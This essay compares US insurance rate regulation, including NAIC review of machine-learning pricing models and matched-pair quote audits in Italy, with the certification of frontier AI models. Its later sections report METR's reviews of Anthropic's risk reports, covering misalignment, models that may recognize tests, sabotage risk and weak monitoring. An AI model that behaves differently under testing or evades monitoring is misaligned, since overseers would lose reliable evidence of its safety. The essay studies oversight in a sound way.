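# Insurance rate regulation as a guide to certifying AI models by black-box testing

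## How insurance prices are regulated and what certifying a model means

Insurance rate regulation is how public authorities control the prices insurers charge and the methods that produce those prices. In the United States, the states do most of this work, each through its own insurance department. They focus mainly on property and casualty insurance, which covers cars, homes, businesses and legal liability. An insurer sets a policy's price before anyone knows what the policy will cost, so every price depends on a prediction. The formula or program that makes the prediction is a pricing model. Insurance departments therefore have long experience deciding, from outside the company, whether an insurer may use a given model, a task that governments and AI developers took up much more recently.

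Insurers now build some of these pricing models with machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) cites surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate. In these surveys, 40% of car insurers in 2021 and 46% of home insurers in 2023 were using, planning or exploring AI or machine learning for rating. Those shares include companies that had only reached the prototype stage.

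### The legal standard

Most states require that a rate not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Swedloff (2020), in *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance*, explains that a rate is excessive if it exceeds the insurer's expected losses, expenses and reasonable profit, minus its investment income. Investment income is subtracted because the insurer earns money on premiums until claims fall due. For a policy with expected claims of $700, expenses of $250, a reasonable profit of $50 and investment income of $40, any price above $960 is excessive. An inadequate rate is too low to cover the claims the insurer should expect, and customers may find out only when the company cannot pay.

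Unfair discrimination has a narrower meaning in insurance law than in ordinary speech. If two equally large groups of drivers cost $400 and $800 per person, and an insurer charges everyone $600, total premiums match total costs, but each driver in the safer group pays $200 too much and each driver in the riskier group pays $200 too little. The rule is meant to prevent this cross-subsidy. Swedloff stresses that it has nothing to do with protected minorities. A price difference between two ethnic groups would satisfy the rule if it exactly matched the difference in their expected costs. States that forbid such pricing do so through a separate ban on using the characteristic. Some states, but by no means all, ban race, religion and national origin as inputs.

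States differ in how precisely they define the test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0752*, a home insurance law that takes effect in July 2027, defines an inadequate rate as one that endangers the insurer's solvency. It allows any rate that is an actuarially sound estimate of all the future costs of the risk, and does not separately define "excessive". California is more precise and uses numbers for two parts of the test. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Section 2644.1*, the commissioner compares a proposed rate with a maximum and a minimum permitted premium.

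States regulate insurance prices partly because they once feared a cartel. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, regional groups of fire insurers pooled their claims data and suggested rates to their members. After Congress left insurance regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, the states passed rate laws, in many cases to keep the industry exempt from federal antitrust rules. Swedloff finds it unclear whether states should still police excessive and discriminatory rates, and cites the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz, who argues that insurers now share less data and compete openly on price. It is easier to justify policing inadequate rates, since an unsound company can undercut sound ones and then fail to pay claims.

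### Who may refuse a rate, and when

An insurer that wants new prices normally sends the department a rate filing, the documents that justify the prices and the method behind them. What the department can do with it depends on the state and the type of insurance. The NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), a chart of every state's rules, distinguishes these main regimes:

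| Regime | When the insurer may charge the new rate | What the regulator may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After approval, or after a set number of days without a refusal | Refuse before any customer pays | California, car insurance and most other lines |
| Flex rating | Without approval if the change stays inside a band | Refuse beforehand only when the change is larger | Oregon, commercial casualty (15% up or down) |
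| File and use | After filing, in some states after a waiting period | Disapprove later | Texas, most lines |
| Use and file | Before filing, if the filing follows in time | Review a rate that customers already pay | Arizona, most lines (30 days) |
| No file | Without any filing | Call for the insurer's records | Wyoming, competitive markets |

Many states mix these approaches. Kentucky lets insurers in competitive markets file new rates after they start charging them, but requires prior approval when a change would move any one policy's premium by more than 25% within a year. Florida car insurers can either file 60 days ahead, or start charging the new rate at once, file within 30 days, and refund the excess if the state finds the rate too high.

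States regulate rates differently because they disagree about how far to rely on competition. Wyoming presumes that a market is competitive and requires no filings until its commissioner finds otherwise. In a drafting note to a model bill, the National Council of Insurance Legislators, NCOIL (2026), invites states to consider abolishing rate filings for every competitive line. California took the opposite approach in 1988, when voters passed Proposition 103. It requires the California Department of Insurance to review and approve most property and casualty rates before use, according to the department's *Rate Regulation Branch* page. The statute, in the text that FindLaw publishes, also bars the commissioner from considering the degree of competition.

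A state can also require insurers to file their rates without having the power to reject them. The NAIC chart lists Illinois as a use-and-file state for car and home insurance, with ten days to file. Yet Hancock (2026), in *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes*, counts Illinois and Wyoming as the only two states that exercised no control over rates. Illinois collected the filings but had no general power to reject the rates in them. This became a political issue after State Farm raised its home insurance rates there by an average of 27.2%, which the company attributed to catastrophe losses from hail, according to Amacher (2026), in *Pritzker Signs Bills Giving Insurance Department Power to Overturn Rate Changes*. In August 2026 the governor signed two laws, one for home insurance and one for car insurance, that give the state this power. Insurers' associations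 opposed both and predicted higher costs and less choice.

Under the home insurance law, an insurer may charge a new rate once it has filed it. The department then has 15 days to call the filing incomplete and 60 days from a complete filing to object, stating where the filing falls short. The company has 30 days to ask for a hearing, and the rate stays in force until a final order. That order can set an end date for the rate and require rebates to customers. The company can take the department to court.

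### A small rating plan at work

A rating plan is the complete set of rules that turns a customer's characteristics into a premium. The simplest common form starts from a base rate and multiplies it by one number for each rating factor. Here is an invented plan for car insurance, with a base rate of $600 a year, applied to one driver:

| Rating factor | This driver | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 25 | 1.40 |
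| Territory | City centre | 1.10 |
| Driving record | One at-fault accident in three years | 1.25 |

The premium is 600 × 1.40 × 1.10 × 1.25 = $1,155. When the driver turns 25 and the age multiplier falls to 1.00, the premium drops to $825. Anyone with the table can work out any customer's price by hand and see exactly how much of it comes from age.

The legal test corresponds fairly closely to the parts of the rating plan. A 10% rise in the base rate raises everyone's premium by 10%, so disputes over excessive or inadequate rates are largely about the overall level. The multipliers determine how much some drivers pay relative to others, so disputes over unfair discrimination are about whether those differences are justified, such as whether drivers under 25 really cost 1.40 times as much to insure as older drivers who are otherwise alike.

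### Where the multipliers come from

For an answer the insurer goes to its past claims. Comparing simple averages would mislead. If young drivers cluster in city centres, part of their extra cost is a city cost, and a plan built on raw averages would charge them for it twice. A generalized linear model (GLM) avoids this by estimating all the effects together. In the form that suits a rating plan, the analyst assumes that the logarithm of a customer's expected claim cost is a sum:

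log(expected cost) = b₀ + b(age) + b(territory) + b(record)

Software then finds the values of b that make the observed claims most probable. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so each b becomes a multiplier. For example, a coefficient of 0.336 for drivers under 25 becomes e^0.336, or about 1.40. The insurer then adds expenses and profit, and perhaps smooths some of the numbers, to produce its table. A GLM can also give a combination of characteristics, such as young drivers in cities, its own effect, but only if an analyst includes that combination.

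A gradient boosting machine (GBM) finds such combinations without anyone naming them. Its building block is the decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Is the driver under 25? If so, does the driver live in a city centre? The training program fits a first tree to the claims data, measures where the predictions are still wrong, fits a second small tree to those errors, adds a fraction of its output to the running total, and carries on for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The prediction is the sum over all the trees. (A random forest, the other common tree-based model, grows its trees separately and averages them.)

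Suppose a GBM has two trees, and their sum is again on the logarithmic scale. One tree adds 0.20 for drivers under 25, and the other adds 0.15 for drivers under 25 who live in a city centre. The multiplier for youth is then e^0.20, about 1.22, in the countryside and e^0.35, about 1.42, in the city, so the table can no longer list a single number for "under 25". With ten factors of ten levels each, a GLM without combinations needs only a base rate and 90 multipliers, while a table with a separate price for every possible customer would need ten billion entries. A reviewer who has the full list of trees can still compute any price exactly, but can't read off why the price is what it is or be sure that none of the ten billion prices is indefensible.

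### Three kinds of access

How much a reviewer can learn about either kind of model depends on the access they are given. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines kinds of access to AI systems that apply equally well to pricing models. With black-box access, a reviewer can only choose inputs, send them to the model and study the outputs. With white-box access, the reviewer can also examine the model's internals. For a neural network, the kind of model behind current AI systems, this means seeing the weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the intermediate computations, and being free to train the model further. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made the model and how people use it, including training data, code, documentation and the results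 of internal tests.

In Casper and colleagues' scheme, the kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most, because someone with only the documents cannot run any tests, and someone with only the weights does not know what data the model was trained on.

Insurance departments work mostly with documents and disclosed algorithms. A complete filing under the Illinois law contains the rates, the manual of rating rules, and the experience and judgment behind the company's interpretation of its data. For a plan like the one above, the manual amounts to white-box access because it contains the whole computation, and the rest of the filing is outside-the-box access. A regulator can often demand this much, and the NAIC, in its review guidance, asks for much more when a model is learned. The filing may still omit part of the computation. If a rating factor is a credit score from an outside vendor,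 the manual can show the multiplier for each score without showing the formula for the score itself, which is a sub-model.

A researcher with no filing to read is in a much weaker position and can only ask for prices. Test-quote studies request premiums for invented or sampled customers and infer the insurer's rating plan from the answers.

### Evaluation and certification

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An insurance pricing model takes a fixed set of fields and returns a premium, whereas a frontier model accepts almost any text, and often images, and can return an essay, a computer program or a sequence of actions. An evaluation of a frontier model is a structured test in which evaluators give it tasks or questions, or try to provoke harmful output, and score the results against stated criteria. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues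 found no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and the publicly known voluntary outside audits had relied mainly on black-box access.

An evaluation produces findings. In certification, a reviewer also concludes that the model meets a stated standard, and that conclusion has consequences, such as permission to sell. In insurance regulation, different institutions do these two jobs. NAIC staff write technical reports on pricing models for the states, but under a draft NAIC manual (2025) they may not recommend that a state accept or reject a model. Only the state decides whether the filing complies with its law.

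A certificate must specify four things to mean anything, and any review practice, in insurance or AI, can be judged by how well it supplies each one.

The standard is what the model must satisfy. In insurance, it is the three-part test, which California partly expresses in numbers. A certificate for an AI model would have to specify, for instance, the kinds of harmful help the model must not give, how rare failures must be, and how much effort people may put into causing them.

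An insurance department judges particular rates and rules, and an insurer in California that wants to change any rate must file a complete new application. Defining what is certified takes more work for an AI product, because the company may place filters before and after the model, connect it to other software, or retrain it. A certificate therefore has to identify the model version and specify which filters and connected software it covers.

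The evidence is what the reviewer relied on and how the reviewer got it. Illinois requires home insurers to use in-state claims wherever there are enough to be statistically reliable, and lets them fill the gaps with claims from elsewhere. Casper and colleagues similarly ask AI auditors to disclose their methods and the access they had, because a clean result from black-box testing is weaker evidence than the same result from a reviewer who could look inside the model.

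The last element is the period and conditions of validity. The California statute forbids an excessive rate to "be approved or remain in effect", so approval there is not final. The conditions also cover what happens if the reviewer does not act. Under the Illinois law, a complete filing counts as compliant if 60 days pass without an objection, and the department cannot extend the deadline. Prior-approval states often have a similar clause, which regulators call a deemer. When such a clause takes effect, the insurer gets the legal benefit of a certificate even if no actuary has examined the model.

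## What an insurer must file about a learned pricing model

An actuary who has 60 days to examine a gradient boosting machine (GBM) needs to know what to ask for. Through the NAIC, state regulators compiled a common list of the information a reviewer may need, published in the white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. According to *Non-GLM Model Documentation* (Kloese, Yu and Perez, 2024), the NAIC's executive committee adopted the white paper in April 2021 with a list designed mainly for GLMs, and an appendix for tree-based models followed in 2022. The white paper is not law and does not change any state's legal standard. Each state's insurance department decides which questions to ask an insurer.

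Suppose a car insurer wants to use a GBM with 400 trees, each at most three splits deep, a learning rate of 0.05 and 22 input variables, one of them a vendor's credit score. The insurer is invented, but the questions it would face come from the NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022). It submits its documents through the System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing (SERFF), which every state can use to receive filings. The appendix contains 80 items and ranks each by when a reviewer needs it:

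| Level | When the reviewer needs it | Items | Examples for a GBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin | 37 | Number and depth of trees, learning rate, data dictionary, a plot and an explanation for each variable |
| 2 | To continue, for all but the most basic models | 24 | Checks for overfitting, stability over time, effect on current customers' premiums |
| 3 | When Levels 1 and 2 leave a concern unresolved | 13 | Correlations among the variables, effect of small changes in one characteristic |
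| 4 | When the concern survives Level 3 | 6 | Variables considered and dropped, data before and after cleaning, access to the people who built the model |

The grading limits the work for both insurers and regulators. The NAIC estimates that an insurer should already have more than half of this information, and that about a quarter of it takes real analysis to produce. The NAIC also tells regulators to request only what would help them understand the filing, because insurers compete on how fast they can bring a new price to market.

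Not every state follows the NAIC's ranking. Arizona's insurance department (DIFI) issued a *Predictive Modeling Checklist* in February 2024 that covers gradient boosting machines (GBMs). The department asks every insurer how it removed variables that it considered but did not use, which the NAIC ranks at Level 4. It also asks for a guarantee that the insurer will keep the modeling data for at least seven years. It asks for coefficients and p-values too, which suit a generalized linear model (GLM), but a GBM has no coefficients, and Kloese and colleagues warn that many of the statistical tests for GLMs no longer apply to tree-based models.

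### What a reviewer learns from the settings

The number and depth of the trees limit how complicated the model can be. A tree three splits deep has at most 2³ = 8 end points, each holding one number, so the invented model contains at most 3,200 numbers. Depth also limits how many characteristics can interact within one tree, here to three. At a depth of eight, which the NAIC considers extremely high, each tree could have 256 end points and the whole model more than 100,000.

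The learning rate is the fraction of each tree's correction that is added to the model. If the first tree's correction for drivers with a recent accident is +0.40 on the logarithmic scale, a learning rate of 0.05 adds only 0.02, and later trees add more if the error persists. Learning rates up to 0.20 are common.

A reviewer uses these settings mainly to check for overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidents of the past data that will not recur. Adding trees always improves the fit to the training data. On data held back from training, the error falls at first and then levels off, and the insurer should explain why it stopped adding trees where it did. At Level 2 the reviewer also gets two lift charts, one for the training data and one for the held-back data. A lift chart sorts customers into groups by predicted cost and compares each group's prediction with its actual claims.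 If the predictions match the claims well on the training data but badly on the held-back data, the model is overfit.

### A reason for every variable

The data dictionary gives each variable's name, type, definition and rationale. At Level 1, the insurer files it with a plot of each variable's relationship to the predicted cost and a rational explanation of why that relationship makes sense.

A common choice is the partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one variable changes and the others keep the values they have in the data. The average can hide the interactions that make a GBM different from a GLM. In the two-tree example in the previous section, being under 25 multiplied the price by about 1.22 in the countryside and 1.42 in the city. If half the customers live in each place, the average effect on the logarithmic scale is 0.275, a multiplier of about 1.32, which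 applies to no young driver in either place. The method also treats the variables as independent, so it can average over combinations that hardly exist, such as 18-year-olds with ten years of driving experience. The NAIC tells reviewers to keep this limitation in mind.

The demand for a rational explanation is more contentious in principle, since machine learning is meant to find patterns that nobody thought to look for. As a compromise, the NAIC does not require a company to prove that a variable causes claims, but says the variable may deserve closer scrutiny if the company cannot sensibly explain it.

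Kloese and colleagues, who review models for the NAIC, ran a small experiment that supports the demand. They added 100 columns of random numbers to an insurance dataset and fitted a GLM. Seven of the columns had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when about five would be expected by chance. They then built a model that included the two random columns with the lowest p-values, and its chart of predicted against actual costs still looked reasonable. A good overall fit therefore cannot justify each variable in a model. The reviewers apply this lesson to models in general, because companies sometimes answer a question about one variable by pointing to the accuracy of the whole model.

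The experiment also shows why a reviewer might want the list of rejected variables. Seven variables that appear to work are weaker evidence if the company tried 100 than if it tried only seven. The list can also reveal that a company dropped a variable for reasons unrelated to cost, even though it predicted claims well. The NAIC's example of such a reason is price optimization, which means setting prices partly by how customers are likely to respond to them. But the NAIC's scheme puts the list at Level 4, so most reviewers would never see it.

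### Enough documentation to reproduce any price

The most demanding item, C.9.d near the end of the appendix, calls for documentation complete enough to reproduce the rate for any theoretical customer and to audit the model's predictions later. The insurer can supply a full set of tree diagrams, equivalent if-else rules, or a table listing the final prediction for every combination of characteristics. This is a Level 1 item, so ideally the insurer includes it in the first submission.

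The if-else version of the two-tree example takes two lines, and the first would be "if the driver is under 25, add 0.20". The invented 400-tree model works the same way but has up to 3,200 end points. The table is practical only for small models, because three characteristics with ten levels each already require 1,000 rows, and each additional ten-level characteristic multiplies that number by ten.

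A filing that satisfies C.9.d gives the regulator white-box access to the pricing model, and a handful of sample records with their predictions lets the reviewer check that the documentation works. But Kloese and colleagues think auditing every prediction for an insurer's whole customer base would be extremely difficult. A computer could quickly run 400 trees for 100,000 customers, but the reviewer would need the trees in usable form and all the customers' data. The NAIC concedes that regulators often can't get the inputs to credit models or to telematics models, which use recordings of how people drive.

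### When the price departs from the model

An insurer can build an accurate model of risk and still charge a rate that differs from the one the model indicates, so another Level 1 item covers every calculation, judgment and adjustment between the indicated value and the rate the company selects. The NAIC warns that measures to soften price changes for existing customers can weaken the link between premium and expected cost, which some states may treat as unfair discrimination.

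Allstate's 2013 filing in Maryland shows what this kind of disclosure can reveal. Allstate's new risk model implied that most of its roughly 93,000 Maryland customers were paying the wrong price, and the company proposed to move them toward the new prices using a second algorithm, which it called a retention model. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, analysed the filing with Consumer Reports. Their article, *Suckers List* (2020), reported that customers who already paid the most could face increases of up to 20%, while increases for other customers were capped at 5%. Customers due a reduction would get a cut of at most 0.5%, or $10 on a $2,000 premium, however large a cut the risk model indicated.

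Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory. A test of the risk model's accuracy would have missed the problem, because the disputed rule operated after the model made its prediction. The journalists could find the pattern years later because the filing was public and included data on how the plan affected individual customers.

### Who reads the filing

Few departments can keep a specialist in every type of model, so the NAIC lends them its own specialists. Under the NAIC's draft manual of June 2025, a state that wants help first signs an agreement, at no cost. It then checks a shared database to see whether another state has already had the same model reviewed. If not, it collects the insurer's documents and sends a request. The NAIC's staff reply within two business days with a date they can finish by.

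The staff read the documentation and write a technical report. The state raises the problems as written objections, which the insurer must answer. The staff set aside time to review two rounds of answers and aim to assess each round within 30 days. If important questions remain, the state calls the insurer to discuss them. All participating regulators can read the report in the database, but the public can't.

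Demand for this service evidently exceeds supply. The draft manual limits reviews to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors active in at least ten states, with exceptions for novel methods and products. Each state can have two initial reviews a month. At least four slots a month stay open for states that must respond to a filing quickly, often within 30 days. The staff used to compare versions of a model that an insurer had filed in different states, but now do so only when they have time. They have also looked at automating part of the work. According to NAMIC (2026), the trade association for mutual insurers, recent training for regulators covered an NAIC project that uses AI to review pricing GLMs.

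The NAIC staff leave objections and the decision to the state. They also do not separately analyse whether a model's inputs correlate with unlawful characteristics or whether it has a disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group. A favourable NAIC report is therefore no evidence on either question, and a state that wants answers must get them another way.

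### Vendor models and trade secrets

The credit score in the invented filing comes from a sub-model the insurer did not build. The NAIC's appendix says to review a sub-model like the main model, starting with the vendor's name, the version, the variables behind the score and any earlier approval. An earlier approval can shorten the review but does not guarantee a new one, because the law may have changed or later claims data may have undermined the model.

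But the insurer may not have the formula. A legal update on Mondaq reports that regulators complain they cannot obtain information about a vendor's model if the insurer lacks it too. Draft minutes from the NAIC (2025) describe a vendor that had left out information. A regulator drafted a bulletin telling insurers they could no longer use that vendor, then dropped it when the information arrived soon afterwards.

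The NAIC is trying to turn this kind of pressure into a standing arrangement, but has softened its proposal. Its *12/9/25 Exposure Draft* (2025) combined vendor registration with access for regulators and model filings at each state's discretion. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025) describes registration under that draft as a requirement. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that by March regulators were considering industry comments that might narrow who had to register and what they had to provide.

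The July draft of the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) makes registration voluntary for vendors. Those that register would describe their governance, report material changes to their models and promise to answer regulators within set times. Each year a senior leader would attest that the vendor's products comply with the law of every state where insurers use them. But if an insurer uses a vendor's model, either the insurer or the vendor must file it as the regulator requests, and a regulator who doesn't get the information may bar insurers from using the model. The insurer remains responsible for the resulting prices. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), the working group was still discussing the draft and hearing comments on August 12.

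Insurers and vendors object partly because of cost and duplication. In a letter collected by the NAIC (2026), one commenter prefers a scheme that identifies vendors who follow certain best practices and otherwise leaves the present system alone, with insurers accountable for compliance. That would cost less, but it would not supply a missing formula. Insurers are already accountable, and that does not help a regulator decide on a model that neither the regulator nor the insurer can see.

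Secrecy is the harder objection. The NAIC acknowledges that much of what a reviewer needs is probably a trade secret, and how well a state can protect it depends on the state's open-records law. Under the July draft, the NAIC would share a vendor's confidential material only with states that have the authority to keep it confidential. Storing the material centrally also creates a risk. In June 2026 hackers broke into the NAIC's systems and published data online (Hemenway, 2026, *NAIC Says Data Taken in Hack Has Been Published Online*). The hackers said they had material from SERFF, but outside experts concluded that they had not taken any. In response, NAMIC called for an assessment of the risk of keeping so much data in one place. The incident strengthens the case for collecting Level 4 material only when a reviewer has a reason to, though it doesn't show that confidential filing is unworkable,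 since the rate filings apparently stayed safe.

### What frontier developers must disclose

Developers of frontier AI models also write documents about their models' safety. A safety framework describes which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. A system card reports a particular model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable or low.

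Several governments now require some of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the kind of material removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks the law or departs from its own framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will require safety frameworks from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws also require companies to report serious incidents. New York placed its new AI office in the Department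 of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's insurers.

Neither law requires official approval before a release. Both resemble the old Illinois insurance system, which required filings but gave the regulator no power to reject them. A company can be penalized for failing to disclose or for misleading the public, but an honest report of a weak safety case satisfies the disclosure duty.

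The European Union comes closer to a file-and-use regime, since providers don't need prior approval. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding and lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself and, where necessary, request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for refusal.

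None of these documents is equivalent to item C.9.d. The nearest equivalent would be the model's weights, together with the software and settings needed to run it, which an evaluator could use to reproduce the model's output for any given text. Reproducing an output would not show why the model gave it or what the model would do with the next text. The published reports instead summarize tests that the company chose, ran and interpreted. An outsider needs something like the NAIC's technical reviewers to judge how far to trust these summaries.

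### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has begun to do this work. In the fall of 2026 it examined the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published in August. The report's section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour without Anthropic noticing. The company also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

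Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because the company's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

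For anyone who wants to treat the review as a certificate, the reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict. A finding that rests on a model's limited capability does not carry over to a more capable model, and it is no evidence that the company's methods will work for that model. An insurance reviewer faces the same problem when a price may well be right but the filing does not show it.

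The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is an argument for having someone outside the company read the full text, even where there are good reasons not to publish it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal report, so they could not check it against underlying records. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers report that its feedback led to only minor changes and none to their conclusions. But a company with a veto can suppress unfavourable reviews, so readers can infer little from a critical published review about any that were withheld.

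METR had better terms for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from models that automate AI research, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself, whereas an insurer can dispute whether its rate is excessive but can't change the definition of excessive between filings. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

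### Which practices need a power to refuse

Shared reviewers are the easiest part of insurance rate regulation to apply to AI. The NAIC's staff have no regulatory authority, so an AI equivalent wouldn't need any either. It would need people who can examine and compare several companies' models. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. Those companies chose to take part, whereas an insurer doesn't choose whether a state asks the NAIC to look at its model.

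Written objections also have a partial counterpart. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version it received in March. METR (2026) also published original and updated reviews of another Anthropic report, and said it would write again if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. As in an insurance filing, the reviewer comments, the company revises its text, and both versions of the review stay on record. But unlike an insurer, which risks losing approval for its rate if it ignores an objection, a developer that ignores METR risks only criticism.

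Companies could answer the lower levels of a graded request voluntarily. They already publish model names, test results and descriptions of safeguards, and a standard list would make their reports easier to compare. The dropped variables would correspond to the evaluations a company ran and left out, the safeguards it tried and abandoned, and the earlier versions of the model that failed. The more damaging this material is, the less reason a company has to volunteer it. The threat of a ban may get companies to answer such requests. One vendor's missing information arrived after a regulator drafted a ban, and the regulator never had to issue it.

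The power to refuse approval also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. METR could say only that Anthropic was probably right but had given inadequate evidence. A regulator in a prior-approval state who reached the same view of a rate filing could reject it until the insurer supplied better evidence.

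## Test quotes: learning how a model prices by asking it

An insurance department usually already has the insurer's pricing formula, so it uses test quotes for sample customers to check the insurer's documents and to see whom a new plan would hurt. Journalists and researchers usually have to rely on the quotes alone.

### Checking a model the regulator can already see

At Level 2 of its list for tree-based models, the NAIC asks for 5 to 10 sample records and an explanation of how the filed documents lead to each prediction. In the earlier two-tree example, the documents give a multiplier of about 1.42 for a driver under 25 in a city centre. If the insurer's model outputs 1.50 for that driver, the filing is missing something, perhaps a third tree or a later adjustment. But the insurer normally picks the records, and may not pick the unusual customers for whom the running model's output differs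 from what the documents predict.

A premium calculator, which the NAIC ranks at Level 3, is a spreadsheet or similar tool that returns the price for any set of customer characteristics. The reviewer chooses the characteristics, so they can change one slightly and see how the premium changes. If the premium jumps from $900 to $1,300 when a driver's commute goes from 14 to 15 miles, the cause may be a split in the model's trees that is based on very few claims, and the reviewer can ask for the data behind it. Insurers may consider the calculator proprietary.

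Sample records and calculators show what happens to individual customers, but a department also needs to know how many customers a change affects. At Level 2 the insurer prices every current customer under the new plan and compares the result with what they pay now. It reports the spread of the changes and the largest increases and decreases, with enough information to explain them. Suppose three customers pay $800, $1,000 and $1,200, and a new plan would charge each of them $1,000. The average premium would stay the same, but the customer who paid $800 would pay 25% more. Data of this kind exposed Allstate's plan in Maryland, described in the previous section.

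A re-run on current customers gives common types of customer the weight they have in reality, which a test on invented customers can't do. It leaves out combinations of characteristics that no current customer has, so a calculator is still useful for testing those.

### Changing one field at a time

Outsiders can learn something from just two quotes. In 2002 an Italian-Nigerian policy adviser phoned an Italian car insurer twice, giving a different nationality each time, and the price changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*. Researchers call two such requests a matched pair. A careful study takes more steps:

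1. Choose a complete, plausible customer and request a price.
2. Change one field, leave all the others alone, and request another price.
3. Repeat the original request unchanged. Any difference in price shows how much quotes move for unrelated reasons, such as an update to the model or an experiment on the website.
4. Do the same for many other customers, because the effect of one field may depend on the rest. Being young may cost more in a city, for example.
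5. Compare the differences between matched pairs with the differences between identical requests.

This test works best when the law bars insurers from using a field that customers have to fill in. If s and s′ are two values of that field and x is everything else about the customer, the price f should satisfy f(s, x) = f(s′, x). Any repeatable difference shows that the field affects the price, even if the tester doesn't know the insurer's claims costs.

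### The Italian car insurance audits

Italy was a good place for such a test. In 2011 the European Court of Justice barred insurers from using gender to set premiums, and in 2014 the Italian insurance regulator, IVASS, asked companies to stop using country of birth. The IVASS request was not binding. Insurers continued to ask for both gender and country of birth on their websites.

For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues collected quotes from a comparison website in July 2020. They varied gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, yearly mileage and claims history, which gave 2,160 permissible profiles. They grouped these into 180 blocks of 12 profiles that differed only in gender or birthplace, and requested each block's quotes together in random order. They planned to end each block by repeating its first request, but because of a mistake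 they did so in only 71 blocks. They gathered 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit with quotes from January 2024 and added marital status, education and profession. The price differences in this table are medians and refer to the average of the five cheapest quotes that each profile received:

| | Fabris and colleagues | Rondina and colleagues |
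|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 2,160 | 7,680 |
| Companies | 9 | 6 |
| Born in Rome, not Milan | +€7 | +€2 |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | +€53 | +€113 |
| Born abroad, not in Milan | Romania +€39, Laos +€78, Ghana +€84 | China +€128, Morocco +€252 |
| Woman and man within €5 of each other | 39% of pairs | 78% of pairs |
| Identical requests within €5 of each other | 89% of pairs | 98% of pairs |

Both audits give strong evidence that birthplace affected the quotes, since quotes for different birthplaces differed far more, and more often, than quotes for identical requests. It is harder to tell whether insurers' behaviour changed between the audits. The gap between Naples and Milan roughly doubled, but the second audit dropped 18-year-olds and residents of Rome, and no foreign country appeared in both. The website had also begun to block automated requests, so Rondina and colleagues had to enter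 some profiles by hand and test fewer values. A regulator could avoid this problem by ordering the company to answer.

A surcharge for being born in Laos is hard to defend as a measure of risk. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy when Fabris and colleagues did their study, so hardly any insurer could have estimated the surcharge from claims. One company had earlier told Italy's anti-discrimination office that birthplace indicated the country where a person had learned to drive. Fabris and colleagues could largely rule this out for one insurer, whose own website they tested in December 2020, because the site asked when the driver had come to Italy. Their invented driver had arrived two years before getting a licence. Even so, the median surcharge for being born in Ghana or Laos instead of Milan was €213, and in about one pair of quotes in twenty it was €1,116 or more.

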